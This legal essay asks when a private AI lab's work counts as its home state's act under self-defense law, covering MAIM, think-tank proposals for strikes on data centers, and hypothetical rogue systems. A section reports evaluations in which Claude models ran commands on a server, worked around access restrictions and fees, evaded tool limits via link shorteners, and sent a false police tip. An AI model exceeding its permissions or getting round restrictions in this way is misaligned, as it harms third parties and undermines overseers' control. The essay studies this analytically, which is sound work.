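# Attributing a private AI developer's work to its home state under self-defense law

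## Why does it matter in law who builds a dangerous AI system?

International law forbids states to use force against one another, but makes an exception for a state defending itself against an armed attack. The diplomats who drafted that exception mostly had attacks by other states in mind. The most capable AI systems, however, come from companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build Chinese rivals. People in the field call these companies frontier labs.

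Suppose a government believed that a foreign lab was close to finishing a system that could ruin it, and wanted to stop the work by force. To call the strike self-defense, it would ordinarily have to show that the lab's home state (the state where the lab has its legal seat and does its main work) was responsible for the system. Lawyers call this step attribution, which means treating the conduct of a person, group or company as the conduct of a state. If attribution fails, the government would have to argue that it may use force inside a country that has done nothing to it, which is very close to what the modern law on force exists to prevent.

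### The ban on force and the exception

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty to which almost every state belongs, prohibits members from threatening or using force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The article protects territory regardless of who owns the buildings on it, so a missile that hits a company's data center in another country is force against that country.

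The Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on force. The first is force authorized by the Security Council, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a decision. Since the leading labs are in the United States and China, the Council can't be expected to authorize a strike on one of them. The second is Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (the UN's main court) treated an armed attack as a grave use of force, distinguished from lesser ones by its scale and effects. The defending state may do only what is necessary and proportionate, and must report to the Security Council at once. States and scholars disagree about whether the attack must already have begun or need only be imminent.

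Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the attack. The usual answer is a state, because Article 2(4) binds states in their relations with each other, and an exception to it most naturally concerns what states do to each other. Also, if defensive force could be used in a country that attacked nobody, that country would lose the protection of Article 2(4) through no act of its own. In its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the Court described Article 51 as covering an attack by one state against another. Several judges objected, and a number of governments, including the American one, claim a right to defend themselves directly against armed groups abroad. A government that wanted to strike a lab might try to rely on that claim, but the claim is contested.

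### How a company's act becomes a state's act

A state can act only through people, so the law needs rules for deciding which people count. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in 2001 in its Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts widely treat their rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states without their signature. Four of them could reach a company:

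- Article 4: the acts of a state organ, such as a ministry or an army, are acts of the state.
- Article 5: so are the acts of an outside body that the state's law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, when it is exercising that authority.
- Article 8: so are the acts of people who follow the state's instructions or work under its direction or control.
- Article 11: so are acts that the state afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own.

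Outside rules like these, the law does not attribute a company's conduct to a state merely because the company has its headquarters and pays taxes there. The state may still be responsible for its own failure to restrain the company, but that is a separate wrong. Most of the difficulty comes from Article 8, because international courts have disagreed about how much state control it requires.

Attribution settles whose act something was, but it does not make the act an attack. A government that proved beyond doubt that a foreign state had trained a powerful model would still need to show that this amounted to an attack.

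To claim self-defense, a state that strikes a private AI lab in another state must show a link between the lab and that state, or some substitute for the link. The state that was struck does not have to show any link to the lab, because the strike hit its territory. If the attacking state has neither the link nor a substitute, its own strike may well be the armed attack, and the other state would then have the right of self-defense.

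### Why the reactor cases give little help

The best-known strikes on suspected weapons programs hit government programs. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad, and Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defense. The Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487. French companies had built the reactor, but this made no difference to anyone's legal argument because the Iraqi state had ordered it and ran it. Iraq had no bomb, and the dispute was over whether Israel had a right to act before Iraq got one.

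The same was true in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Lawyers disagreed over whether Iran had attacked or was about to, but they had no reason to dispute whose plants these were, since the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, a government body, runs them.

An AI lab differs from an enrichment plant in its ownership. Private shareholders, some of them foreign, may own its chips, staff contracts and finished model. The model that a rival state considers a threat may also be in commercial use, such as answering customer emails for an insurance company. The lab may also train it on rented machines in a third country, so a strike on those machines would hit that country's territory rather than the home state's. Lawyers will find plenty about timing in the legal material on the Osirak strike, but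 almost nothing about these issues.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The question has practical importance because people with some influence are discussing such strikes. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, a state that seeks sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals might quietly degrade a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or, at the extreme, physically attack data centers. The three believe that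 the great powers already live under this arrangement and, as Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that it is worth strengthening.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critical reply, describes MAIM as a "hyperactive" version of mutual assured destruction in which preemptive action is a constant danger. It quotes the argument's central passage, in which a rival's vastly more powerful AI would be a national security emergency, so "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". That passage refers to the racing party only as "a rival state" and does not mention the company that would be developing the AI.

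Other strategic writing makes the same simplification. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game between two main players, the United States and China. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In the simplest version of the game, a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Later versions add repeated play, AI-derived "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. A two-player model may be good for studying incentives, but it cannot help with attribution because it already treats whatever a lab does as its country's move.

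Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks MAIM into three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will then attack American AI development, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The two countries' roles could also be reversed. Delaney puts the claims at roughly 70, 60 and 60 percent, each conditional on the ones before, which gives about a one-in-four chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. The possible attacks, in order of escalation, are cyberattacks, covert sabotage, the assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear strikes.

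The paper treats both countries as single actors throughout, though Delaney concedes that this suits China better than the United States, where "many independent private companies make key decisions about AI development". The paper defends this simplification on the ground that Washington would probably take a more active role once Chinese attacks began. That is a reasonable forecast, but it would fail as a legal argument because the attacker needs its justification when it strikes, before Washington has stepped in. Article 11 requires the state to adopt the company's earlier work as its own, and protecting the company after it has been bombed falls well short of that.

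Sabotage of a private AI lab can be easier to attribute to a state than the lab's own work. Delaney imagines China secretly hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or blow up data centers. If the facts came out, Article 8 would easily attribute the sabotage to China, because the saboteurs acted on its instructions. It would remain as uncertain as before whether the lab's work could be attributed to the United States.

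In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to past administrations, published *Superpowers and AGI*, by the former White House official Jacob Stokes. The paper assumes that AGI is imminent or already here and considers what the United States and China would do. Its recommendations for Washington include rehearsing when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first.

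Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing in the body of the report that a lagging state could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The report also lists bombing the data centers as an option. The Taiwanese news outlet 愛傳媒, in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), reports that Stokes said at an online event in early September that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking such extreme measures. Stokes also accepted that a strike could lead to full-scale war between the two countries.

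The phrase "the leading state's AGI systems" attributes the systems to the state without the evidence a lawyer would need. Elsewhere in its summary, CNAS more carefully describes China's approach to AGI as a messy and still-developing mix, and says that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the guiding goal of "the AI community in China". That leaves some separation between the government and the country's AI researchers, so a legal case for striking would have to connect the researchers' work to the government.

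### Is there a legal basis in any of this?

These sources contain very little about what the law permits, and none of Delaney's three claims concerns it. The closest Delaney comes is to remark that physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects lie far outside current "rules/norms of engagement", but this is offered as a reason to doubt that China would strike, and Delaney adds that strategic thinking can change quickly. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* asks whether AGI could tempt states into war and which variables raise or lower the pressure. A state can be tempted to do something unlawful, so answering that would not settle the legal question. The summary of the CNAS report recommends an exercise on when and how to intervene, but does not discuss what right a state would have to do so.

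Stokes does make a legal argument for one option, stealing the technology, on the grounds that China has allegedly stolen American intellectual property. Even if that argument works for espionage, it cannot justify bombing. An otherwise unlawful act taken in response to an earlier wrong is a countermeasure, and Article 50 of the Articles on State Responsibility prohibits countermeasures that use force.

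The case for MAIM rests on state survival, which carries some weight in this area of law. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's survival at stake. But a state claiming self-defense would still need to point to an armed attack. The Court also held that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be illegal, which is a problem for MAIM because it is meant to work mainly by threat. A government that announced a policy of bombing any lab that crossed some line would therefore need a legal basis when it made the announcement.

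This criticism may be a little harsh, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were predicting and recommending state behavior, not writing a legal brief, and states do not always get legal advice before they act. Still, a government that acted on these ideas would have to report to the Security Council under Article 51, and it would find little in this literature to include in that report.

### The Chinese replies

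Chinese commentators answered CNAS within days. The sharpest reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper. Hu (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* ("If the US military strikes Chinese data centers, China should hit back at targets on American soil"), argued that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation, first against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and then against targets in the United States itself. He wrote explicitly as a private citizen and retired journalist, and noted that officials on neither side discuss such scenarios in public. The piece is evidence of how people in China might react to a strike, but it does not state the Chinese government's legal position.

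Hu never asks who owns the Chinese data centers, and legally does not need to, since force against Chinese territory is force against China. The list of targets is harder to justify legally, because many of the American data centers in the Asia-Pacific belong to companies and are in third countries. To hit them in response to something the US military did, China would have to explain why it may attack a cloud company's building in, say, Japan, and what Japan had done to warrant it. Hu treats company property as American, much as Stokes treats it as Chinese.

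*鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, objected that CNAS had turned a technological hypothesis into a reason to attack Chinese "civilian infrastructure". The objection is serious, but it falls under the law on conduct in war, which allows a party already at war to target military objectives but not civilian buildings. Self-defense law governs whether a state may resort to force in the first place, which depends partly on whether another state is behind the work inside the data center. A data center can be civilian even if the government owns it, and a military objective even if it is privately owned.

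In Washington, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, also opposed such strikes. He called them reckless because they would risk war between two nuclear powers over what a data center might be used for, 愛傳媒 reported. The two governments were meanwhile preparing their first formal talks on AI safety.

### One lab, five relationships

In a simple example, country A fears an AI system that company L is building in country B. L has its legal seat in B and does all its work there, so B is clearly the home state and no third country's territory is involved. Only B's role varies, so the legal arguments can be tested one at a time.

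1. **B only licenses L.** A ministry has given L permission to train large models and can withdraw it. B has no other role.
2. **B holds a voting minority stake.** B's treasury owns a tenth of the shares, say, and votes them. The other shareholders can outvote it.
3. **B's military buys L's models.** The army is a large customer, though L sells much the same models to banks and hospitals.
4. **B orders a particular training run or operation.** An official tells L to train the model that A fears, or to use a model against A's computer networks, and L obeys.
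5. **L's system acts abroad against L's wishes.** The system breaks into the controls of A's power grid. Nobody in L or in B's government told it to, and L is trying to shut it down.

States routinely license airlines, own shares in banks and buy trucks from manufacturers, and nobody concludes that the airline's crashes or the bank's frauds are acts of state. Attributing an AI lab's work to its home state would require more than any one of these ties. A real lab might have all three at once, and the combination might supply some of what is missing.

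In the fourth variant, B has given instructions, which Article 8 refers to, but it has ordered two different things: an operation against A's networks and a training run. The operation could seriously harm A, while the training run by itself would only make A more afraid.

In the fifth, A has a real injury and can show where it came from, but no human chose to inflict it. Article 8 attributes the conduct of a "person or group of persons", and it is far from obvious that software acting against its maker's wishes is either.

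## What act would be attributed to the state?

Even if country B's government wholly owned company L, staffed it with civil servants and approved every training run, country A would still have to identify something B had done to it that amounted to an armed attack, and training an AI model doesn't obviously qualify.

### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Either condition can hold without the other. If state B's army holds an exercise on B's own territory, the exercise is attributable to B but breaches no obligation. If a private citizen of B shoots at state A's border guards, A suffers the kind of harm that the law on the use of force exists to prevent, but the shooting is not attributable to B.

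Causing something is not enough to make it attributable to a state. B gave L a license, let it import chips and connected it to the power grid, so the system would not exist without B, but that alone does not make the system B's doing in law. Lawyers determine whether the state acted before they consider what its act caused. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, quotes Roberto Ago, an early drafter of the rules at the International Law Commission, for whom attribution had "nothing in common with a link of natural causality".

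For self-defense, the breach must also have the scale and effects of an armed attack, though not everyone accepts that threshold. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, notes that the United States treats "use of force" and "armed attack" as the same thing, so it would need less harm than most governments before claiming the right to respond. Under either threshold, A could point to L's training of the system, the system's release or operation, or something the system does on its own.

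### Training

A training run in B may last for months, but it damages nothing and injures nobody in A. Judged by its scale and effects, it is not an armed attack, and it would not be one even if B owned the computers.

Buchan, a law professor at Reading, interprets the ban on force as covering only acts that harm people, property or infrastructure. On this view, even sending troops into another country is not a use of force if they harm nothing, although other scholars disagree, citing the UN's 1974 Definition of Aggression. Buchan also argues from state practice that planting software with attack capabilities in a foreign network does not count as force until the software does damage. By that standard, a model that has never left B's data centers is even further from being a use of force.

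International law also puts few limits on arming. In *Nicaragua*, the Court found no rule that limits a state's armaments, apart from limits the state has accepted. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin divides peacetime preparation for war into arms development, the positioning of forces, intelligence work and military training, and concludes that the Charter's rules do little to govern any of them. Lubin thinks this is a serious failing and wants the law to develop, so there is no reason to suspect him of understating the existing rules.

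Some preparation does break the Charter, because Article 2(4) bans threats as well as force. Lubin mentions military maneuvers and the massing of ammunition along a border. If B announced that its new model would shut down A's air defenses unless A gave up a province, that would clearly be a threat. But self-defense under Article 51 requires an armed attack, and a threat is not one. A could take its complaint to the Security Council, but the threat alone would not entitle it to bomb B.

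In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which draws on their chapter in a 2024 book, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen found it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI would qualify as a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, which rules out self-defense. They were examining how the United States might lawfully sabotage China's AI, so they would presumably have welcomed a legal basis in Article 51. They concluded that corrupting training data by cyber means could often stay below the threshold of force. Models have become far more capable since 2024, but developing a more capable model is not an attack, just as a rival's development of a better fighter jet is not.

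A could reply that a training run differs from building a missile. A missile sits in its silo until someone decides to launch it, so building it and firing it are separate acts. But if an AI system could escape its developers' control, finishing the training run might be the last human decision before an attack, with almost no gap between preparation and attack. Roscini cites the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein's term "interceptive" self-defense, which means responding to an attack that has started but has not yet landed. A could try to put the training run in that category, like a missile already in flight.

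The comparison fails because a missile in flight already has a target and a trajectory, while nobody can say that an unfinished model will attack anyone, let alone A. A has only a prediction, so its claim is one of anticipatory self-defense.

### Releasing or operating the system

L might release its model by selling access to it, or by publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Neither harms A unless someone then uses the model to cause harm. In *Nicaragua*, the Court held that giving rebels weapons and logistical support could be unlawful force or intervention but was not an armed attack. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the market is further removed from any resulting violence than a government that arms guerrillas.

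If L, on an official's orders, used the model to disable A's air traffic control and planes crashed, few lawyers would deny that A had suffered an armed attack. The use of AI would not matter, because the Court said in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion that the Charter's rules apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon. In the fourth variant, B's orders make both the network operation and the training run attributable to B, but only the network operation could be an armed attack.

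Harm without physical damage is harder to classify. Buchan reports that a growing number of states would count a cyber operation as force if it wiped data or disabled networks with effects comparable to a conventional attack. A few, including Norway, would extend this to operations that cause widespread economic damage. Buchan thinks that goes too far, because the ban on force is aimed at violence, while other rules, such as the one against intervention, deal with economic harm.

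This matters because much of what governments fear from a rival's AI is not violence. The loss of power that Delaney's argument depends on could happen because foreign firms beat a country's own in every market and foreign diplomats outmaneuver its own in every negotiation. That might be a catastrophe for the country's government, but even the broadest of these definitions covers hostile operations, not the loss of a competition.

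### How early may a state strike?

If the training run is not itself an attack, A must claim to be acting against a future one. Roscini distinguishes imminent attacks from merely possible ones. Several scholars allow a defensive strike against an imminent attack, though this is disputed. Roscini finds no basis in either the text of Article 51 or the general practice of states for a strike against an attack that is merely possible. A's claim therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "imminent", which has narrower and wider readings.

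The narrow view of when a state may use force before it is attacked goes back to the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River, seized the boat on the American side and set it on fire. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Roscini's modern version is nearly as strict. It requires the attack to be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything but force.

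A training run falls far short of this test. Over several months, A has time to deliberate, protest, negotiate, impose sanctions and go to the Security Council. L's data center is in much the same position as the *Caroline*, a private vessel in a country at peace with Britain. Webster thought that only a clear and absolute necessity could justify hostile acts there.

The wider reading is known as the "last window of opportunity". Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepted a version of it. A state may act if its attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state will lose its chance to defend itself effectively unless it acts now. On this view, the number of days left is not decisive, because some weapons are so fast or so well hidden that a state that waited until the attack was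 close would act too late.

This is A's best argument, and it fits AI unusually well. While L is training the model, the work is in a few large buildings that A can find. After that, the model is a file that L can copy to data centers around the world, and if A's worst fears are right, the system will help B defeat anything A tries. A government that believed this could sincerely say that its last chance to act was before training ended.

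But the test requires someone committed to attacking as well as a closing window, and L is committed to finishing a product. B's government may want the military advantage the product would bring without having decided to use the product against A. If A fears that the system will escape everyone's control, the test fits even worse, because no one has planned an attack.

Many lawyers reject the test itself. Roscini cites an article by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who wrote in its title that the test is "Not the Law" and shouldn't be. Heller published it in June 2025, two days after American bombers hit Iran's nuclear sites. One difficulty is that the window depends on the defender's weakness as well as the attacker's plans. A state that is falling behind can always say that its chances are getting worse, so without a strict rule on commitment, the test would let declining powers strike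 rising ones at any time.

Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, offered a more flexible approach in 2012. He wrote his principles for attacks by non-state groups, but the eighth, on imminence, has influenced the wider debate, and the British and Australian governments endorsed it in 2017. It contains five factors, which a state weighs along with any other relevant circumstances:

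- The nature and immediacy of the threat. The run may last for months, and any harm would come later still. This counts against A.
- The probability of an attack. Nobody has a proven way to estimate this for a system that does not yet exist, and A would be relying on arguments about how such systems might behave.
- Whether the expected attack belongs to a continuing pattern of armed activity. If neither B nor L has ever attacked A, it does not.
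- The likely scale of the attack and the damage it would do. This is where A is strongest, since it fears ruin.
- The likelihood of later opportunities to act effectively with less harm to others. A would say that there will be none once L can copy the model, although B could answer that A has not yet tried the peaceful options.

Bethlehem added that a state need not know where an attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking that one is imminent. A would therefore not have to describe exactly how the system would hurt it. But A would still need that basis, and a general worry about powerful AI probably would not be enough.

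A legal rule that let the scale of a danger make up for its low probability would permit too much. Every state with nuclear missiles poses some small chance of destroying its rivals on any given day, so the rule would allow those rivals to bomb it whenever they liked. Bethlehem gave no weights to scale and probability, however, so a government could argue that even a one percent chance of national destruction is enough. That argument is not silly, and people reason this way about other risks.

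Better evidence could change the result. Suppose A obtained a copy of a genuine order from B's government to use the system against A's grid and missile forces as soon as L finished it. The training run would then be a late step in a planned attack, and supporters of the last-window test and of Bethlehem's factors would have a serious case for letting A act. Under the *Caroline* formula, A might still have to wait, at least while B could be stopped by other means. The difference in this example is B's decision to attack, which A could not have inferred from the model's capabilities.

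### When the system itself does the harm

Suppose instead that the system has already caused the harm, and did so without orders. A no longer has to show that an attack is imminent, but it does have to connect the system's conduct to L, and L's conduct to B. If it cannot do both, it has not shown an armed attack by B, however severe the harm.

Most legal writing about the link between a system and whoever is behind it concerns autonomous weapons. Paola Gaeta, writing on war crimes, argues that the person who uses such a weapon is always the one who carries out the attack, even when the weapon hits something the user did not intend. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) suggests instead that if armed forces ever field weapons that can rewrite their own operating rules beyond a set framework, it might be fairer to treat the weapons as agents of the state,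 much like state organs.

Both positions hold someone responsible for the machine, but neither fits a commercial model well. An army builds or buys a weapon and uses it itself, but L may train a model that a bank in a third country runs on its own servers, and the bank's employee may give it the task that goes wrong. If the user is the one who acts, the act might be the bank's and not L's. If someone had stolen the weights, the user would be the thief. A would have to find out who was running the system before it could say whose conduct it was, which could take some time with a widely available model.

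The proposal about agents does even less to connect L to B, because it applies to a state that fields the weapon, and B has fielded nothing. One could treat the system as L's agent by analogy, but that would attribute the act only to a private company, and A would still need one of the attribution rules to attribute it to B. If L did count as an organ of B, B would be responsible even for acts beyond its instructions, which would matter a great deal for software that ignores them.

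### Does it matter that nobody meant it?

B might say that an accident cannot be an armed attack. This is one of the more active disputes in this area, and two articles in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026) bear directly on it.

Buchan argues that a state can breach the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter without intending to and without being negligent. Most specialists who have written on the point think that a state breaches the ban only if it means to use force, and they generally require hostile intent toward the state that is harmed. On their view, if state B's military sent software to spy on state A's networks and the software wrecked them by mistake, B would not have used force.

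Much of the argument is about how to read a few incidents. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew had an outdated map. China protested loudly but did not expressly invoke the ban on force, and supporters of the intent requirement take this as a sign that mistakes fall outside it. Buchan replies that China described the bombing as an attack on its embassy and a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", while Russia said it violated the Charter. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and Iran argued that the act would be unlawful even if the crew had misidentified the plane. But Iran also alleged gross negligence, so that case fits a fault-based rule at least as well as Buchan's.

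Recent government statements on cyber operations give Buchan better support. Australia and New Zealand consider the effects that a state intended or could reasonably have expected, and the African Union also refers to expected effects. None of the official statements that Buchan surveyed makes intention a condition, although an American one from 2012 lists it among the relevant factors. The statements cover cyber operations in general, and most governments were not trying to settle the question of accidents, but several could have required intent and did not.

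In Buchan's account, causation limits responsibility. A state is responsible only for harm that would not have happened but for its conduct and that a reasonable state in the same position could have foreseen. If its surveillance drone crashes in a storm, the state is responsible for the damage if the storm was forecast, but not if it was a freak event. Taking precautions is no defense if the harm was still foreseeable. A state that plants a virus in a sealed nuclear facility is responsible for the harm if a technician accidentally lets it out, because viruses are known to spread.

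This standard is demanding for AI, because a state that deploys a system without adequate testing has no good reason to rule out anything the system might do, and in that sense can foresee almost all of it. Buchan applies the standard even to a system that develops an ability to attack that nobody gave it, arguing that states should not deploy systems whose behavior they cannot predict with reasonable confidence, and should answer for the results if they do. This argument is as much about how the law should work as about what states have accepted. Nuno Marques, writing on an international law blog, reaches a similar position and regards AI as strengthening an existing shift from intention to foreseeable effects.

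Katie Johnston's article in the same volume deals with armed attacks rather than the wider ban on force. Johnston argues that the definition of an armed attack has no mental element, so it does not matter whether a human or a machine started the violence, or whether either was mistaken. Using AI does not make the violence graver either. Johnston expects rules outside self-defense law, notably those on attribution, to settle many of the difficulties, and warns against distorting the definition of an armed attack to pre-empt them.

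Buchan and Johnston agree that intention is unnecessary, but they treat accidents differently. Under Buchan's test, a well-tested system that did something unforeseeable would not put its state in breach of the ban on force, and it would be odd to call the result an armed attack. Johnston's argument has no comparable exception, though it starts from something that already qualifies as force. The International Court has been less clear than either. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), it doubted American claims of armed attack partly because nobody had shown that Iran aimed a particular missile or laid a particular mine to hit American ships. A government accused over an AI accident would cite that passage.

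Even if Buchan and Johnston are right, their arguments help A less than it might hope. They concern force that has already occurred, where one can work backward from the damage. Before any force has been used, intent is often the best evidence of what is coming, which is why the last-window test requires commitment. Buchan also writes about states that deploy AI, and removing the intent requirement does not make a company's deployment an act of the state.

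### The fifth variant

Incidents faintly like the fifth variant, in which L's system acts abroad against L's wishes, have already happened on live websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, suggesting it had seen someone matching a description.

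These incidents were nowhere near armed attacks. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, and a false tip to the police is a nuisance rather than violence. The government sites it mentions were American, as is the company, so those cases did not involve one state's conduct toward another. Self-defense law would become relevant only if the harm were far more serious, crossed a border, and were linked to a government.

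The incidents are still relevant, first because they happened during evaluations and internal use, before any customer was involved. They show that a lab can affect the outside world while it is still testing a model, so A might have more than preparation to complain about before L releases anything. Second, they make similar behavior easier to foresee. Buchan, writing before the disclosure, doubted that current systems could go beyond the abilities their developers had given them and start attacking networks. Running commands on someone else's server is much milder than shutting down a network, but a developer that has seen its models do it can hardly claim that the next intrusion was unforeseeable.

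Suppose now that L's system, once inside the controls of A's power grid, causes a week-long blackout, and hundreds of people die in hospitals and traffic accidents. Its scale and effects could well make this an armed attack, and in Johnston's view it could be one even if no human intended it.

The link between the system and L looks fairly strong if L was running the system on its own machines. L trained it, gave it internet access and perhaps knew of earlier incidents. L is now trying to shut it down, which shows good faith but does not undo any of this, at least if the standard Buchan proposes for states is applied to a company.

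L's conduct is not attributable to B. B did not instruct L to attack the grid, and L did not decide to attack it either. B licensed L, which may make B one of the causes of the blackout, but licensing L does not make the blackout B's act. If B's cyber command had been running the same software, the blackout would be the act of a state organ, and A would have a strong claim that B had attacked it.

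A could still accuse B of failing to prevent the harm, or claim a right to use force against L directly, but neither argument claims that B attacked. Either way, A would also have to show that force was necessary. While the intrusion continues, the quickest way to end it is probably to help L's engineers regain control of the system, and a missile strike on L's offices might kill those engineers.

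## How much control makes a private body's acts the state's?

Suppose that B, besides licensing L, had paid L's engineers, chosen its managers, supplied its computers and discussed with L which foreign networks to break into. At some level of involvement, B would become legally responsible for what L did. International courts have tried to define that level in cases about guerrillas in Nicaragua and Serb soldiers in Bosnia, so applying their conclusions to an AI company means arguing by analogy.

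The International Court of Justice (ICJ) uses two tests. If a body depends completely on the state, it counts as a state organ, and the state is responsible for everything the body does in that role. Otherwise the state is responsible only for particular acts it ordered, or for operations over which it had "effective control". The UN tribunal that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY, proposed a looser test, "overall control", for organized armed groups.

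### What the United States did for the contras

The contras were rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government that took power in Nicaragua in 1979. Nicaragua argued before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that the United States had recruited, paid and commanded the contras, so their acts were acts of the United States. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ (1986) found that small armed bands had existed before the United States got involved, but that it had then "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized" the main rebel force, the FDN. According to press reports, the contras grew from about 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983.

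The CIA supplied rifles, mortars, uniforms, boots and radios. It paid the leaders' salaries, paid Argentine officers to train recruits until its own people took over the training, and passed on intelligence about Sandinista troop movements. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, said in an affidavit that the CIA had chosen or approved the general staff. He also said the CIA told the rebels in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops, then gave them the opposite instruction in 1984. The Court accepted that the contras had planned a number of operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers.

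Even so, the Court refused to treat the contras as an organ of the United States. Nicaragua had to show both that the contras depended on the United States and that the United States had actually used the resulting power "in all fields". The United States could have cut off its aid at any time, which gave it a great deal of potential control, but the Court found no clear evidence that it had used that control so extensively. The contras also kept fighting after Congress stopped authorizing military aid from October 1984. The Court thought they had probably been completely dependent in the early years, but it could not establish how far the United States had used that dependence to control them.

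The distinction between having power and using it matters for regulators too. In the first variant, B can withdraw L's license and perhaps ruin the company. Unless it uses that threat to run the company, B has only the kind of potential control that the United States had over the contras.

Nicaragua's other argument concerned particular crimes by contra fighters, including murders, torture and kidnappings. The Court held that American participation in financing, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their whole operation was not enough by itself, even if it was "preponderant or decisive". The Court reasoned that the contras could have committed the crimes without American control. Nicaragua needed to prove that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which the crimes took place.

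In the same judgment, the Court found that the United States was involved enough in some other attacks for them to count as its own acts. The CIA also employed Latin Americans whom it called "unilaterally controlled Latino assets", or UCLAs. They used speedboats, launched from a mother ship that the CIA had apparently leased, to attack Nicaraguan ports and oil facilities. The Court attributed these raids to the United States because American agents had helped plan, direct, support and carry out these specific operations, although nobody proved that American soldiers took a direct part. If B's intelligence service worked with L's staff in this way on a break-in at A's power company, A would have a good case that the break-in was B's act.

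B could also act wrongfully without L's acts being attributed to it. In 1983 the CIA gave the FDN a manual on psychological warfare that recommended "neutralizing" judges and officials after gathering local people to accuse them. The Court held that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by distributing the manual, but it did not attribute any resulting killings to the United States. By the same reasoning, if B's army gave L a guide to disabling power grids, B would be responsible for providing the guide, but A would still have to prove who controlled the attack.

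### Why the Yugoslavia tribunal wanted a looser test

Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against civilians in 1992. Some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international. The Yugoslav army had officially withdrawn that May, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army it left behind was still fighting for Yugoslavia. The trial judges applied the effective control test and decided it was not. On appeal, the ICTY (1999) rejected that test.

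The prosecution argued that the appeal judges could avoid this by leaving *Nicaragua* alone, since that case concerned the responsibility of states and not the guilt of individuals. The judges rejected the argument because they thought both kinds of case first required deciding when a private person acts for a state, and that question needed a single answer.

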